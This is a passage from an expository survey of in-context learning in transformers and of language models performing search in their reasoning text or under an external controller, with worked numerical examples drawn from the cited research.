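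Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single layer of linear attention on regression problems and gave it no information about gradient descent. Its predictions were nearly identical to those of one gradient step, even for inputs on a different scale from those in training. The trained weights also matched the ones derived by hand, once the researchers had corrected for rescalings that don't affect the output. This is much stronger evidence that the layer implements gradient descent than a match in predictions alone. However, the network was very simple, and the researchers expected their results on linear attention to explain only a limited part of what happens in ordinary transformers. With just a few more layers, training produced an algorithm that improved on plain gradient descent by correcting for the curvature of the error surface.

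Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, worked with standard transformers, softmax included. They proved that a fixed number of layers can carry out a gradient step on one example. They also gave a construction for ridge regression, whose solution is

$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where the rows of X are the inputs, y holds the outputs and λ is the penalty. The inverse is the hard part. Their construction uses a known formula for updating an inverse when one example arrives, so a deeper network can take in the examples one at a time. With a single input, the whole expression reduces to the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x² plus λ.

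### What trained networks resemble

Training may not find either method, and predictions alone can mislead about which one a network uses. For the pairs (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.8), ridge regression with a penalty of 5 gives a slope of 4.8/(5 + 5) = 0.48. One gradient step with η = 0.2 gave the same slope, so nobody could tell the two methods apart on this data. For the pairs (1, 1.2) and (1, 0.8), the gradient step gives 0.2 and ridge regression gives about 0.29. Akyürek and colleagues therefore averaged the differences between a network's predictions and those of each candidate method over many random datasets.

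On noise-free problems with eight input variables, a 16-layer transformer's predictions were close to those of least squares and much further from those of a gradient step or an average over the nearest examples. The agreement with least squares held even with fewer than eight examples, when infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. In those cases, the transformer's predictions matched those from the set with the smallest overall size. This is a sensible default because the training program drew the true coefficients from a distribution centred on zero.

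Adding noise to the data gives a sharper test. If the coefficients have variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², the best possible predictor is ridge regression with a penalty of σ²/τ², which shrinks the coefficients more towards zero as the noise increases. Akyürek and colleagues varied both variances, and in every setting the network's predictions best matched ridge regression with the optimal penalty.

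Smaller networks matched different methods. One-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, though the match was not very close. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more came closest to least squares. So the method a network ends up with depends on its size as well as its training data.

Akyürek and colleagues trained small classifiers or regressors, called probes, to read information from the network's activations. The probes could recover the product Xᵀy from about the seventh layer and the fitted coefficients from about the twelfth, the order one would expect if the network computed the coefficients from the product. But a probe only shows that the information is present, not that the network uses it. There are also signs that the network wasn't following the theorists' constructions. The probes had to be nonlinear, although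 the constructions store these quantities linearly, and the trained networks got close to ridge regression with narrower layers than the ridge construction needs.

### Two ways to choose a method

In the experiments of Akyürek and colleagues, the training setting fixed the noise level, so a network could have the right penalty built into its weights. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether one transformer could handle several kinds of problem and identify each kind from the data. They designed two mechanisms for this.

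In pre-ICL testing (ICL stands for in-context learning), the network computes a summary of the data and uses it to decide which method to apply. For example, it can choose between fitting a line and logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. The test scores each output in the data as 1 if it is exactly 0 or 1, 0 if it is clearly neither, and between 0 and 1 if it is close to either, then averages the scores. For outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 0, the average score is 1, so the network applies logistic regression. For outputs of 1.2 and 1.8, the average score is 0, so it fits a line. A single attention layer with six heads can compute this test exactly.

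In post-ICL validation, the network holds out some of the examples, fits several candidate methods to the rest, and then compares their errors on the held-out examples. Suppose the training pairs are again (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.8), the held-out pair is (1, 0.9), and the candidates are ridge regression with penalties of 0 and 5.

| | Penalty 0 | Penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 4.8/5 = 0.96 | 4.8/10 = 0.48 |
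| Prediction at x = 1 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Error against 0.9 | 0.06 | −0.42 |
| Squared error | 0.0036 | 0.1764 |

The network keeps the slope of 0.96, so for a query of 3 it outputs 2.88 instead of the 1.44 that the other slope would give. If noise had made the held-out output 0.5, the squared errors would have been 0.2116 and 0.0004, and the network would have selected the other slope. A single held-out pair is an unreliable basis for this choice, and the guarantee that Bai and colleagues prove depends on the held-out error being close to the true error.

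All the candidates run in parallel in the same forward pass, and the number of attention heads grows in proportion to the number of penalties. The final choice takes three layers. The output can be a blend of all the candidates whose held-out error is close to the lowest, so the model doesn't always select just one.

The same layers that do the fitting also perform the test and the comparison, so neither mechanism needs a separate controller. The input does not specify which method to use.

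### One transformer and two noise levels

Bai and colleagues also trained transformers on a mixture of problems. In one experiment, half of the sequences had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and half had 0.5, and the network had to infer the noise level from the examples. There were 20 inputs, and each coefficient had a variance of 1/20, so by the formula above the best penalties are 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 and 0.25 × 20 = 5.

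A single transformer came close to the best possible error on both tasks. With 20 examples in the context, it did better than ridge regression with any one fixed penalty. Two other networks, each trained on one noise level, did almost perfectly on the task they were trained on and worse on the other. In a second experiment, one transformer nearly matched least squares on regression problems and logistic regression on classification problems.

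Bai and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for transformers that replace the softmax in attention with a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. They also prove that if training finds the weights with the lowest error on enough sequences, the resulting network will predict almost as well as possible on new ones. They don't prove that gradient descent finds those weights, or that a network with a low error uses either of their mechanisms. In the experiments with the two noise levels, both the ReLU architecture and a standard GPT-2 transformer had near-optimal errors.

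The main theorem about mixed noise also gives only a weak bound for contexts as short as those in the experiment. For K noise levels and N examples, it bounds the extra error by an unspecified constant times (log K/N)^(1/3). For two noise levels and 20 examples, this expression is about 0.33. By the same measure, always answering zero has an error only slightly above 0.5. The trained network did much better than the theorem guarantees, so the theorem can't explain the network's performance.

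Another problem with calling this algorithm selection is that ridge regression uses the same formula whether the penalty is 0.2 or 5. A network that estimated the noise and set the penalty accordingly would produce the same results while storing only one algorithm. The experiment with regression and classification is more convincing, since logistic regression minimises a different kind of error and has no comparable formula. Even there, the evidence is only that one network gets good results on both tasks. Bai and colleagues say only that such a network is likely to be selecting to some extent, and they leave open how it works internally.

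### One Bayesian average

Another account does without selection. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model treats the examples as evidence about a hidden task and averages over the possibilities:

$$p(y \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{\text{tasks}} p(y \mid \text{task, context})\; p(\text{task} \mid \text{context})$$

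Each task contributes its own prediction, weighted by how probable the task is after the examples. No task has to win.

Training to minimise squared error should produce something like this, because the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is always the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probability. Such training pushes a network towards this Bayesian average, whatever its internal mechanism. For the mixture of noise levels, Bai and colleagues note that the exact Bayesian predictor is a mixture of ridge regressions, one for each noise level, with weights that depend on the data in a complicated way. They see their validation mechanism as a general way of approximating such predictors.

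The Bayesian account describes which outputs the network should give, and the selection account describes a way of computing them. With plenty of data they agree, because one task ends up with nearly all the probability. Their predictions differ when the context leaves the task in doubt. If the examples so far make it 70% probable that the slope is 0.96 and 30% probable that it is 0.48, the Bayesian average is 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.816, so the answer for a query of 3 is about 2.45. A network that picks one method would answer 2.88 or 1.44.

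A Bayesian network and one that only compares held-out errors also differ in how much the training mixture matters. If nine-tenths of the training sequences had low noise, the Bayesian network would lean towards low noise when the examples were ambiguous. The other network's choice would not depend on how common each task had been. One could test this by training two networks on different proportions of the same tasks and comparing their answers on short, ambiguous contexts.

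The noise experiment does not establish whether the network switches between methods. The noise level is most uncertain in very short contexts, but the penalty makes little difference there. A single example leaves the coefficients unknown in 19 of 20 directions, so every method has a large error. The validation mechanism can also blend close candidates, so its outputs may look like an average. Showing that a network switches between methods would require contexts in which the candidates give very different predictions and the evidence supports them about equally.

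### Outside the training mixture

A stored method is more useful if it works on problems that training didn't include. Garg and colleagues tested their linear-regression network on unfamiliar data by adding noise to the outputs, although it had trained on noise-free examples, and by drawing the query from a different region than the examples. Its predictions remained reasonably accurate. Accuracy also fell only slightly when they scaled queries to between a sixteenth and twice their usual size. The underlying function was still linear in all these cases, so the method the network had learned was still suitable.

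Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on mixtures of several families of functions. When a new function belonged to one of those families, the networks identified the family from the context and predicted nearly as well as possible. They failed in various ways on functions from outside the mixture, even on simple extrapolations.

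The networks in these experiments generalise well within a family of functions and poorly beyond it, so the training mixture largely determines what the context can select. This counts against the idea that a network can combine its stored methods into new ones. It fits the Bayesian account fairly well, because a family that never occurred in training has a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. But the Bayesian account can't mean that the network literally averages over its training tasks. If Garg and colleagues' network had averaged over its 10,000 training coefficient vectors, it would have settled on the one that fitted best and made large errors on new functions. It didn't make those errors, because training had taught it the whole family of linear functions from a finite sample. Under other conditions, training may lead a network to memorise its tasks instead.

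### Choosing in stages

In the mechanisms of Bai and colleagues, the network makes one choice. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) studies networks that make a series of smaller choices, where what each layer extracts from the examples depends on what earlier layers extracted. The paper limits how many numbers each layer can extract. A deep network and a shallow one can then have the same total limit, and differ only in that the deep network can extract the numbers in stages.

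Whether it helps to see each result before choosing the next measurement depends on the problem. If the hidden coefficients follow a Gaussian distribution, the uncertainty left after a measurement is the same whatever the result. A network then gains nothing by waiting, and a single layer that makes all the measurements does just as well.

The answer changes when the coefficients have a tree structure. For example, the coefficients might form a binary tree with three levels and seven nodes, where only those along one path from top to bottom matter. A three-layer network can measure the top node, use the result to choose a branch, and measure the next node on that branch, so all three of its measurements are on the path. A one-layer network has to choose its three measurements without any information about the path, so most of them may be off it.

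Raj and Reddy trained linear-attention transformers on such problems and found that the results matched the theory. They also altered internal activations and confirmed that the summary of the task in the middle layers controls what later layers extract. This causal intervention is better evidence of selection inside a network than good predictions are. However, the network here selects the next measurement within one method, not a different method.

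The number of examples probably explains the apparent conflict between the Gaussian result and Akyürek and colleagues' finding that deep networks came closer to least squares than shallow ones on Gaussian coefficients. Raj and Reddy's calculation assumes an unlimited number of examples, which cover every direction of the input evenly. With a few dozen examples, the coverage is uneven, and a network needs more steps to correct for it.

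### Beyond regression

Theorists have also extended these constructions to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. One basic task is to estimate the value of a state, meaning the total reward that the agent can expect from there on. Temporal-difference learning does this by moving each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

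$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\bigr)$$

If the estimate for a state is 2, the reward is 1, the next state's estimate is 3, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5, the new estimate is 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 2.7 − 2) = 2.85. Early proofs that a transformer's layers can carry out such updates on experience in the context relied on linear attention. Newer proofs cover ordinary softmax attention, with each layer performing one round of updates. They also show that the required weights are among the optimal solutions to a particular training objective. These proofs are about evaluating a fixed policy and don't involve a choice between learning algorithms.

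Sampling is another extension. Adibi, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as In-Context Samplers*, give a transformer a set of points from an unknown distribution and ask it for a new point from the same distribution. They prove that a frozen transformer with ordinary softmax attention can run a closed-form diffusion sampler. This procedure starts from a random point z and moves it in small steps towards a weighted average of the examples. At time t, which runs from 0 to 1, the weight of example x_i is proportional to

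$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - t x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-t)^2}\right)$$

Suppose the examples are 0 and 4, t is 0.5 and z is 1.5. The scaled examples are 0 and 2, with weights of about 0.02 and 0.98, so their weighted average is 1.96. With a step size of 0.1, the sampler's update rule moves z from 1.5 to about 1.99. Attention is well suited to computing this average because softmax turns scores into such weights. The feedforward part of each layer then moves z. The same network weights work for every dataset of a given size and dimension.

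Adibi and colleagues also trained a transformer on points that formed the outline and eyes of a face, with no mouth. When they put mouth-shaped points in the context, the network generated new points along that curve. It didn't need a new method to do this, because a sampler that moves points towards the examples in its context works for a mouth as well as for an eye. The result therefore only resembles the kind of success that Yadlowsky and colleagues didn't find.

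Adibi and colleagues gave several pretrained language models, including Llama 3.3 70B, lists of words from one category, such as animals or cities, and tracked the models' internal representations of the words from layer to layer. The representations spread out towards a uniform distribution in the middle layers and became structured again near the output. Closed-form diffusion doesn't reproduce this pattern. A sampler that first spreads points out and then reverses the process resembles it more closely, but Adibi and colleagues offer this only as an analogy and don't claim to have found a sampling algorithm in these models.

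## The view that a policy can learn to search in its own reasoning text

The small transformers that learned regression did all their computation in one forward pass. A search takes many steps that depend on one another. On this view, a model can learn to take those steps in the text it generates, as in the written searches for 4, 7, 8 and 8. Ordinary text seldom records failed attempts, so researchers have mostly taught the skill directly. They run a conventional search program on thousands of problems, write out what it did as a sequence of tokens, and train a transformer to continue such records. The trained transformer then has to produce the whole record for a new problem without the program.

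The model is trained with the usual next-token prediction loss, or one very close to it, so what it learns depends mostly on what the records contain.

### Records of an agent learning

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a separate reinforcement-learning agent on each of many tasks and saved its whole learning history, from its first attempts to mastery. They then trained a transformer to predict an agent's next action from all of that agent's earlier observations, actions and rewards. The loss included only the action predictions.

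One of the tasks was Dark Room, a 9 × 9 grid with a goal that the agent can't see. The agent knows only its own position and gets a reward when it reaches the goal. Each attempt, or episode, lasts 20 steps. In a typical history, the agent wanders at first, finds the reward by chance, and in later episodes heads there more and more directly. To predict the later moves, a transformer must use the earlier part of the history that shows where the reward appeared. A context of only one episode wouldn't include the improvement from one episode to the next, so Laskin and colleagues used a context that covered several.

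The trained transformer improved at new tasks by trial and error with its weights frozen, and it needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated. A likely reason is that the original algorithm started from nothing on every task, while the transformer had seen many tasks of the same kind.

Two comparisons on a simpler problem suggest that the transformer trained on learning histories had learned a method for finding good choices, not just which choices are usually good. The problem was to choose among ten slot machines over 100 plays, and the histories came from a standard algorithm that favours machines with high average payouts or few plays so far. A transformer trained only on expert play did badly, presumably because an expert already knows which machine to choose, so its record contains no examples of finding out. In the other comparison, Laskin and colleagues made the odd-numbered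 machines better 95% of the time in training, then reversed this for the test. The transformer trained on histories handled the reversal better than RL², an earlier method that trains a network by reward over several episodes.

However, *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) points out that the method can require training thousands of agents to get enough histories, and that the transformer's ability to learn from context can fade as training goes on. The histories also contain each agent's actions and rewards but not the weight updates that improved it, so the transformer has to work out each improvement inside its layers.

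### A* search written out in full

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A**, recorded the computation performed by A*, a classic algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* scores each state by adding the number of steps taken to reach it to an estimate of the number still needed, and always explores the state with the lowest score next. In a maze, the estimate is the distance to the goal ignoring walls.

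For a 3 × 3 maze with the start at (0, 2) and the goal at (1, 0), Lehnert and colleagues give this record, read line by line:

```
create 0 2 c0 c3     close 0 2 c0 c3
create 0 1 c1 c2     close 0 1 c1 c2
create 0 0 c2 c1     create 1 1 c2 c1     close 0 0 c2 c1
create 1 0 c3 c0     close 1 0 c3 c0
plan 0 2     plan 0 1     plan 0 0     plan 1 0
```

"Create" adds a cell to the list of cells to explore, and "close" marks it as explored. The two numbers after each "c" are the steps so far and the estimate of the steps left. In the third line, (0, 0) and (1, 1) both score 2 + 1 = 3. A* breaks the tie by picking (0, 0), though (1, 1) would have led to the goal just as quickly.

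Lehnert and colleagues trained some transformers, with 15 million to 175 million weights, on such records and others on the final plans alone. When the search always broke ties the same way, each maze had exactly one correct record. The models trained on records reproduced the whole record, thousands of tokens long, without an error on more than 90% of new mazes. For a record of 2,000 tokens, that means roughly one error per 19,000 tokens. The models trained on plans alone did much worse when training data was scarce, even though their outputs were about a tenth as long. They did comparably well on small mazes but fell further behind as the mazes grew.

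This is strong evidence that a trained network can carry out a search in text, at least in a language designed for the purpose. Each step is easy because Lehnert and colleagues built the records so that the text so far always determines the next token. The evidence does not extend to mazes described in English.

They then tried to improve on A*. They retrained the model on records of A* runs that broke ties at random, so that it could write many different searches for the same problem. For each training problem, they sampled several searches and kept any that found a shortest plan in fewer tokens than the original record. They fine-tuned the model on these shorter searches to produce Searchformer. They tested it on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked spots and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Searchformer found an optimal plan for 93.7% of new puzzles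 and took up to 26.8% fewer search steps than A*.

Lehnert and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they conclude that the model no longer imitates A* and has discovered a new way of planning. Part of the saving probably comes from better tie-breaking, which still follows A*'s rules. But with an estimate of this kind, A* has to explore every state that scores below the length of the best plan, however it breaks ties. Any further saving would mean skipping some of those states, as if the model had a more accurate estimate of the distance left. The model would then lose A*'s guarantee of finding a shortest plan, but it would still be doing something close to A*.

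### Several strategies in one training set

A model trained on one algorithm's traces can't show whether a single policy has learned several procedures. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) mixed traces from twelve strategies. The task was Countdown, a version of the game of 24 in which the target varies, here from 10 to 100.

Two of the strategies were depth-first searches, and ten were breadth-first searches that kept only the best one to five states at each stage. Half of the twelve scored a state by how far the sum of its remaining numbers was from the target, and the other half by how far that sum was from the target's factors. With a target of 24, the pair {7, 12} has a sum of 19, which is 5 away, and the pair {4, 6} has a sum of 10, which is 14 away. The first rule therefore ranks {7, 12} higher, even though it can't make 24. But 10 is only 2 away from the factors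 8 and 12, so the second rule ranks {4, 6} higher, and 4 × 6 = 24.

These strategies discard many states and often miss a solution. Only 57% of the 500,000 traces in the training set reached the target, and Gandhi and colleagues kept the failed traces too. The traces show the states the program visited and where it backtracked, but not the scores that guided it.

A transformer with 250 million weights, trained from scratch on this mixture, solved 51.27% of problems that used new sets of numbers. An identical model trained only on correct solutions solved 25.73%, although it had seen more of them (500,000 versus 285,000). The search model did slightly worse than the average of the programs it had learned from, but it had to do the arithmetic itself and made about two mistakes per search.

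To find out which strategy the model was using, Gandhi and colleagues measured the overlap between the states it visited and the states each strategy visited. The overlap was highest, at 0.57, for depth-first search with the sum rule and lowest, at 0.27, for one of the breadth-first searches. They conclude that the model doesn't mainly use any one strategy.

What the model does instead is less clear. Suppose it copied the depth-first strategy perfectly on a third of the problems and copied other strategies on the rest, where its overlap with depth-first averaged 0.35. Its overall overlap with depth-first would also be 0.57. So this average doesn't show whether the model switches between whole strategies or blends them within a single search. Comparing each trace with all twelve strategies separately would help. Training also gave the model little incentive to choose a strategy that suited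 the problem, since it rewarded imitation of successful and failed searches equally. The claim that the model selects suitable strategies is therefore largely untested at this stage.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further with two methods that reward success. STaR repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its own successful searches, and the other method, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards correct and short searches. Accuracy rose to 55.6% and 56.5%, and successful searches visited about 65 states on average instead of 75. Both models' searches shifted towards the states that the factor rule favours. This is some evidence of selection, because the models moved towards ways of searching that worked, but they did so across all problems rather than choosing a way of searching for each one.

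The tuned models also solved about 36% of the problems left unsolved in the training data. This is less impressive than it sounds, because another of the twelve strategies might have solved many of them. On a harder set that none of the twelve could solve, the model succeeded on about 1% before tuning and up to 4% after. Even these problems are hard only for programs that prune heavily, since there are so few ways to combine four numbers that a simple program could check them all almost instantly. A fairer baseline would be the same twelve strategies with some random variation in what they discard.

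Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, tested whether such a model can continue a search it did not start. Given the first correct move of a Countdown solution, it finished the problem 72.8% of the time, although it had not been trained on searches that began this way. This suggests that it had learned how to continue a search and hadn't just memorised whole traces. Yet given two correct moves, it still failed on about 8% of problems, even though it only had to choose one of four operations to combine the last two numbers.

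Moon and colleagues used correct solutions to produce better training data. They took a failed search, found a point where it had reached a correct partial solution, replaced one of the moves it tried there with the correct one, and deleted everything after that. The model then continued from the repaired text. Because the earlier dead ends stayed in place, the result still resembled text the model might have written, which made it better for fine-tuning than a solution placed at the start. They report an accuracy gain of 13% over the original model, and 20% when they added reinforcement learning.

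### The case for one model

Xiang and colleagues give two reasons to train a model to run these searches, even though an outside program can run them without losing its place. First, a model that writes its search in one text can see every state it has visited and so avoid repeating work. This matters more in language than in board games, because two branches of an argument may express the same idea in different words. Second, training can change the search once it is part of the model's output. The model chooses the order of exploration as it writes, so a reward for success can influence that order. When a program ran the search for 24, training on the model's suggestions could not have changed the order in which the program explored them. It is much less certain whether training a model to search in its own text can produce procedures that it didn't already have.

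The strength of the first reason depends on how well the model uses its context. Xiang and colleagues examined written reasoning from OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length. They found that the reasoning returned to earlier points, as one would expect from a search, but also that many steps repeated earlier ones in different words. They don't claim that these models were running a tree search.

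Their experiment tested a simpler kind of search, in which a model makes complete attempts at a problem and determines when to stop. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems. Each training example had zero to seven earlier attempts in the context, followed by a correct solution and a stop marker. The fine-tuned model could make up to eight attempts. It averaged 2.45 attempts on the easiest problems and 5.84 on the hardest.

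This pattern is hard to explain if the model stopped at random. In training, every number of attempts from one to eight was equally likely, so a model that had learned only their frequency would have averaged about 4.5 at every level of difficulty. It must have picked up some sign of whether an answer was right, or at least of how hard the question was. But the model learned much less about how to benefit from trying again, and its accuracy was only 2% better than that of the model Xiang and colleagues started from. They blame the small training set and a mismatch between their fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning that Llama had already been through.

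Instructions alone worked even less well. When Xiang and colleagues prompted models to reflect, backtrack and verify, up to a quarter of Llama 3.1 70B's solutions contained a statement of error or doubt, compared with at most 0.5% for any model under ordinary prompts. The longer prompts didn't reliably improve accuracy, and solutions with self-corrections were more likely to end with a wrong answer, perhaps partly because models correct themselves more on hard problems. Still, the prompts seem to have made the solutions read more like a search without adding much of the benefit of searching.

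Training on real search traces would be the obvious remedy, but these traces are expensive to produce outside puzzles. A short program can generate half a million traces for the puzzle Countdown. For competition-style mathematics, Xiang and colleagues ran a tree search in which a language model completed each partial solution many times to estimate how likely it was to succeed. Searching on one problem used up to 20 million tokens, cost about $100 and took up to half an hour.

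### Keeping branches apart

A complete search in one text also fills the model's context with abandoned branches by the time the model returns to an early state. Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) argue in *TSLM* that these branches do more harm than good. Their method, tree-structured language modelling, trains a model to list several possible next steps and mark each one as worth expanding, a dead end or the goal. Each promising step then continues in its own context, which contains the steps that led to it and the alternatives listed before it, but nothing from other branches.

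Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B in three ways: on correct solutions alone, on complete searches written as one text, and on trees with separate branches. They gave these success rates:

| Task | Solutions alone | Search in one text | Separate branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 17.0% | 47.0% | 100% |
| Grids up to 10 × 10 | 78.2% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Grids up to 20 × 20 | 33.0% | 81.1% | 91.5% |
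| Grade-school word problems | 55.8% | 55.9% | 61.6% |

On grids larger than 10 × 10, which no model had seen in training, models trained on complete searches succeeded more than twice as often as models trained on solutions. This agrees with the results for A* and Countdown. On word problems, training on complete searches made no difference. The traces for those problems came from another language model's attempts and not from an exact algorithm, so their quality may partly explain this. The large gains so far have come from puzzles with clear states and moves.

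The further gain in the last column isn't entirely due to the model. During use, a program reads the markers, copies each promising branch into a new context and selects which branch to expand next. Kim and colleagues used breadth-first order for their main results and found that depth-first order gave slightly better first answers on word problems (63.1% against 61.3%). The model generates the steps and marks those that look hopeless, while the program sets the order. The program is therefore a separate controller in the sense that matters here, although Kim and colleagues describe the search as internal to the model.

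The same caution applies to another of their results. On 100 versions of the game of 24 with no solution, the tree-structured model correctly gave no answer in 97 cases, while the others almost always made one up. The model marked dead ends accurately, but the program kept count of the open branches and stopped when none were left.

The last two columns still give a rough idea of how much the bookkeeping lowers performance. With the same base model and a similar kind of search, leaving the bookkeeping to the model cut success on the game of 24 from 100% to 47%. This also weakens Xiang and colleagues' case for keeping every visited state in view. Doing so should in principle help, since different orders of moves often lead to the same numbers and a model could skip the repeats, but at this scale the clutter seems to have outweighed the benefit.

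### Search in hidden vectors

Another drawback of writing is that only the chosen token goes into the context, not the hidden vector (a list of numbers) from which the network calculates its next-token probabilities. If two branches look equally good, the text can name only one of them at a time.

Continuous chain of thought removes this restriction. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues fed the network's hidden vector back in as the next input. They started with a model that reasoned in words and, during training, replaced the written steps with vectors a few at a time. The resulting model did better than one that reasoned in words on a logic task that required a lot of looking ahead, but worse on grade-school arithmetic.

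One vector could follow several branches at once. Suppose a graph has arrows from S to A and B, from A to C, and from B to D and E, and the question is whether E can be reached from S. Each node has its own vector, at right angles to all the others. After one step, the hidden vector can be the sum of the vectors for A and B. An attention head compares this sum with the starting point of every arrow in the prompt. The arrows from A and B match, so the head retrieves the vectors for C, D and E together. After two steps, the network has carried out a breadth-first search without writing anything, and it can answer the question by checking whether its hidden vector contains the vector for E.

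Zhu and colleagues proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) that a two-layer transformer can decide whether one node is reachable from another in a number of continuous reasoning steps equal to the graph's diameter, the greatest shortest-path distance between any two nodes. For transformers of fixed depth that write ordinary tokens, the best known guarantee needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of nodes. For a graph with 100 nodes and a diameter of 10, these bounds are 10 steps and on the order of 10,000 steps.

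This is an existence result, and it requires a vector with as many dimensions as there are nodes to keep all the nodes perfectly distinct. A vector of unit length that holds 100 nodes equally gives each a weight of only 0.1, which leaves less room for error than a single written token does. Knowing that E is reachable also doesn't reveal the route. Since there is no text to read, researchers have to examine the vectors to find out whether a trained model is following several branches.

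### The objection from larger graphs

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) provides the most direct evidence against the whole approach. Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to find the next node on a path from a start to a goal in randomly generated graphs. The supply of training examples was practically unlimited, so a shortage of data couldn't explain any failure.

The transformers learned to search small graphs when trained on a well-chosen mix of examples. Saparov and colleagues traced the computation inside them and found that the network keeps, for every node at once, a set of the nodes reachable from that node. Each layer merges these sets, so the distance covered can grow exponentially with the number of layers. But the transformers had more trouble learning the task on larger graphs. Neither adding weights nor letting the model write out its search step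 by step solved the problem. Saparov and colleagues suggest that making models bigger won't be enough to give them robust search.

The failure of written search damages this view most, because text is supposed to provide the extra steps that a forward pass lacks. One reply is that success depends heavily on how the search is written. Lehnert and colleagues' models produced records thousands of tokens long almost without error, in a format where every step follows from the text so far. Another reply is that Saparov and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, while Llama-3-8B already had many relevant skills, such as copying from earlier text. When it wrote its search in one text, it solved 99.7% of problems on grids of familiar sizes and 81.1% on grids up to twice as wide as any it had trained on. This drop supports part of the objection. A proper test would keep the format and the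 model the same and increase only the size of the graph.

Even a model that never made a mistake would be limited by the length of its context. Gandhi and colleagues used four numbers because searches with four numbers fit in a context of 4,096 tokens. With five numbers, a search could take 60,000 tokens, since the fifth number multiplies the possible sequences of operations by 40. Xiang and colleagues found that success on Countdown rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each equal gain in accuracy requires several times as much text as the one before. Longer contexts help, but this growth soon exceeds them. To handle much larger problems, a model has to learn which branches to leave out, and imitating a program's search teaches it only that program's way of choosing them.

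## The view that reasoning needs a separate controller

A model that writes out a long search can lose track of where it is, and the text soon exceeds its context window. One response is to have a program outside the model keep track of states, check plans, and choose how to search. On this view, a language model is good at suggesting steps but can't guarantee that it has copied a state correctly, that a plan works, or that its search method is suitable.

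### The argument for dividing the work

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue this for planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. They point out that a model spends the same time on each token however hard the question is. Checking whether a theorem follows from a set of logical axioms can take an arbitrarily long search for a proof, and when the theorem doesn't follow, the search may never end. A model asked for a yes or no replies as fast as it would to any other question, so it can't have carried out the search. Kambhampati and colleagues think it instead retrieves something similar from its training data.

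This argument works for one-word answers but is weaker against a chain of thought, because a model can write more when a question is harder. Defenders of a separate controller reply that step-by-step prompts and training change the task, but it is unclear why that should count against a model that has learned to write the steps.

Their experiments are more persuasive. In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld disguises the names of the actions and objects in the same problems. A conventional planner does equally well on both because it uses only the rules. Without worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems and 1 of 600 disguised ones, so its success on the ordinary problems depended heavily on the familiar words.

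Kambhampati and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was poor at checking its own answers. They asked it to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour, then to criticise its answer and try again. It did worse than if it had kept its first answer, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended up with a wrong one.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, put the case more generally. The model proposes the next step, and a control process determines whether to accept it, check it, explore an alternative, go back or give up. They describe how errors accumulate with the equation

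$$e_{t+1} = J_t\,e_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where e is the distance between the current state of the solution and the correct one, J describes how a step magnifies or shrinks earlier errors, and ε is the new error that the step adds. If every step multiplies an existing error by 1.1, the error is 6.7 times as large after 20 steps. If every step multiplies it by 0.9, only 12% of it remains. Checking keeps ε small, and going back discards a stretch in which errors have grown.

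Cai and colleagues offer the equation as a way to think about failures, not as a measurement of any model. It also doesn't settle where the control has to be, because a policy that detected its own errors and returned to an earlier step would satisfy it just as well as an outside program. Cai and colleagues accept that the known failures of self-correction concern particular models, prompts and tasks. The case for a separate controller therefore depends on whether outside programs control reasoning better in practice.

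### Tree of Thoughts

The program that ran the search for 4, 7, 8 and 8 at the start was a simplified version of a method that Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, tested on GPT-4. Before the search starts, a person chooses what counts as one step, how the model should suggest steps, how it should judge them and which search algorithm the program should run. For the game of 24, a step is one equation, and the search goes like this:

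1. The program gives the model the available numbers and asks for possible next equations.
2. For each resulting set of numbers, the program asks the model three times whether it can still reach 24. The model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".
3. The program converts these answers into scores, keeps the five best sets and drops the others.
4. After three rounds, only single numbers remain, and the model writes out the best line as a solution.

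The model might rate 5, 5 and 14 as "sure", since they add up to 24, and 1, 2 and 3 as "impossible", since they are too small to reach 24. The model supplies both the suggestions and the judgements. The program stores the states, ranks them and chooses which ones to give the model next.

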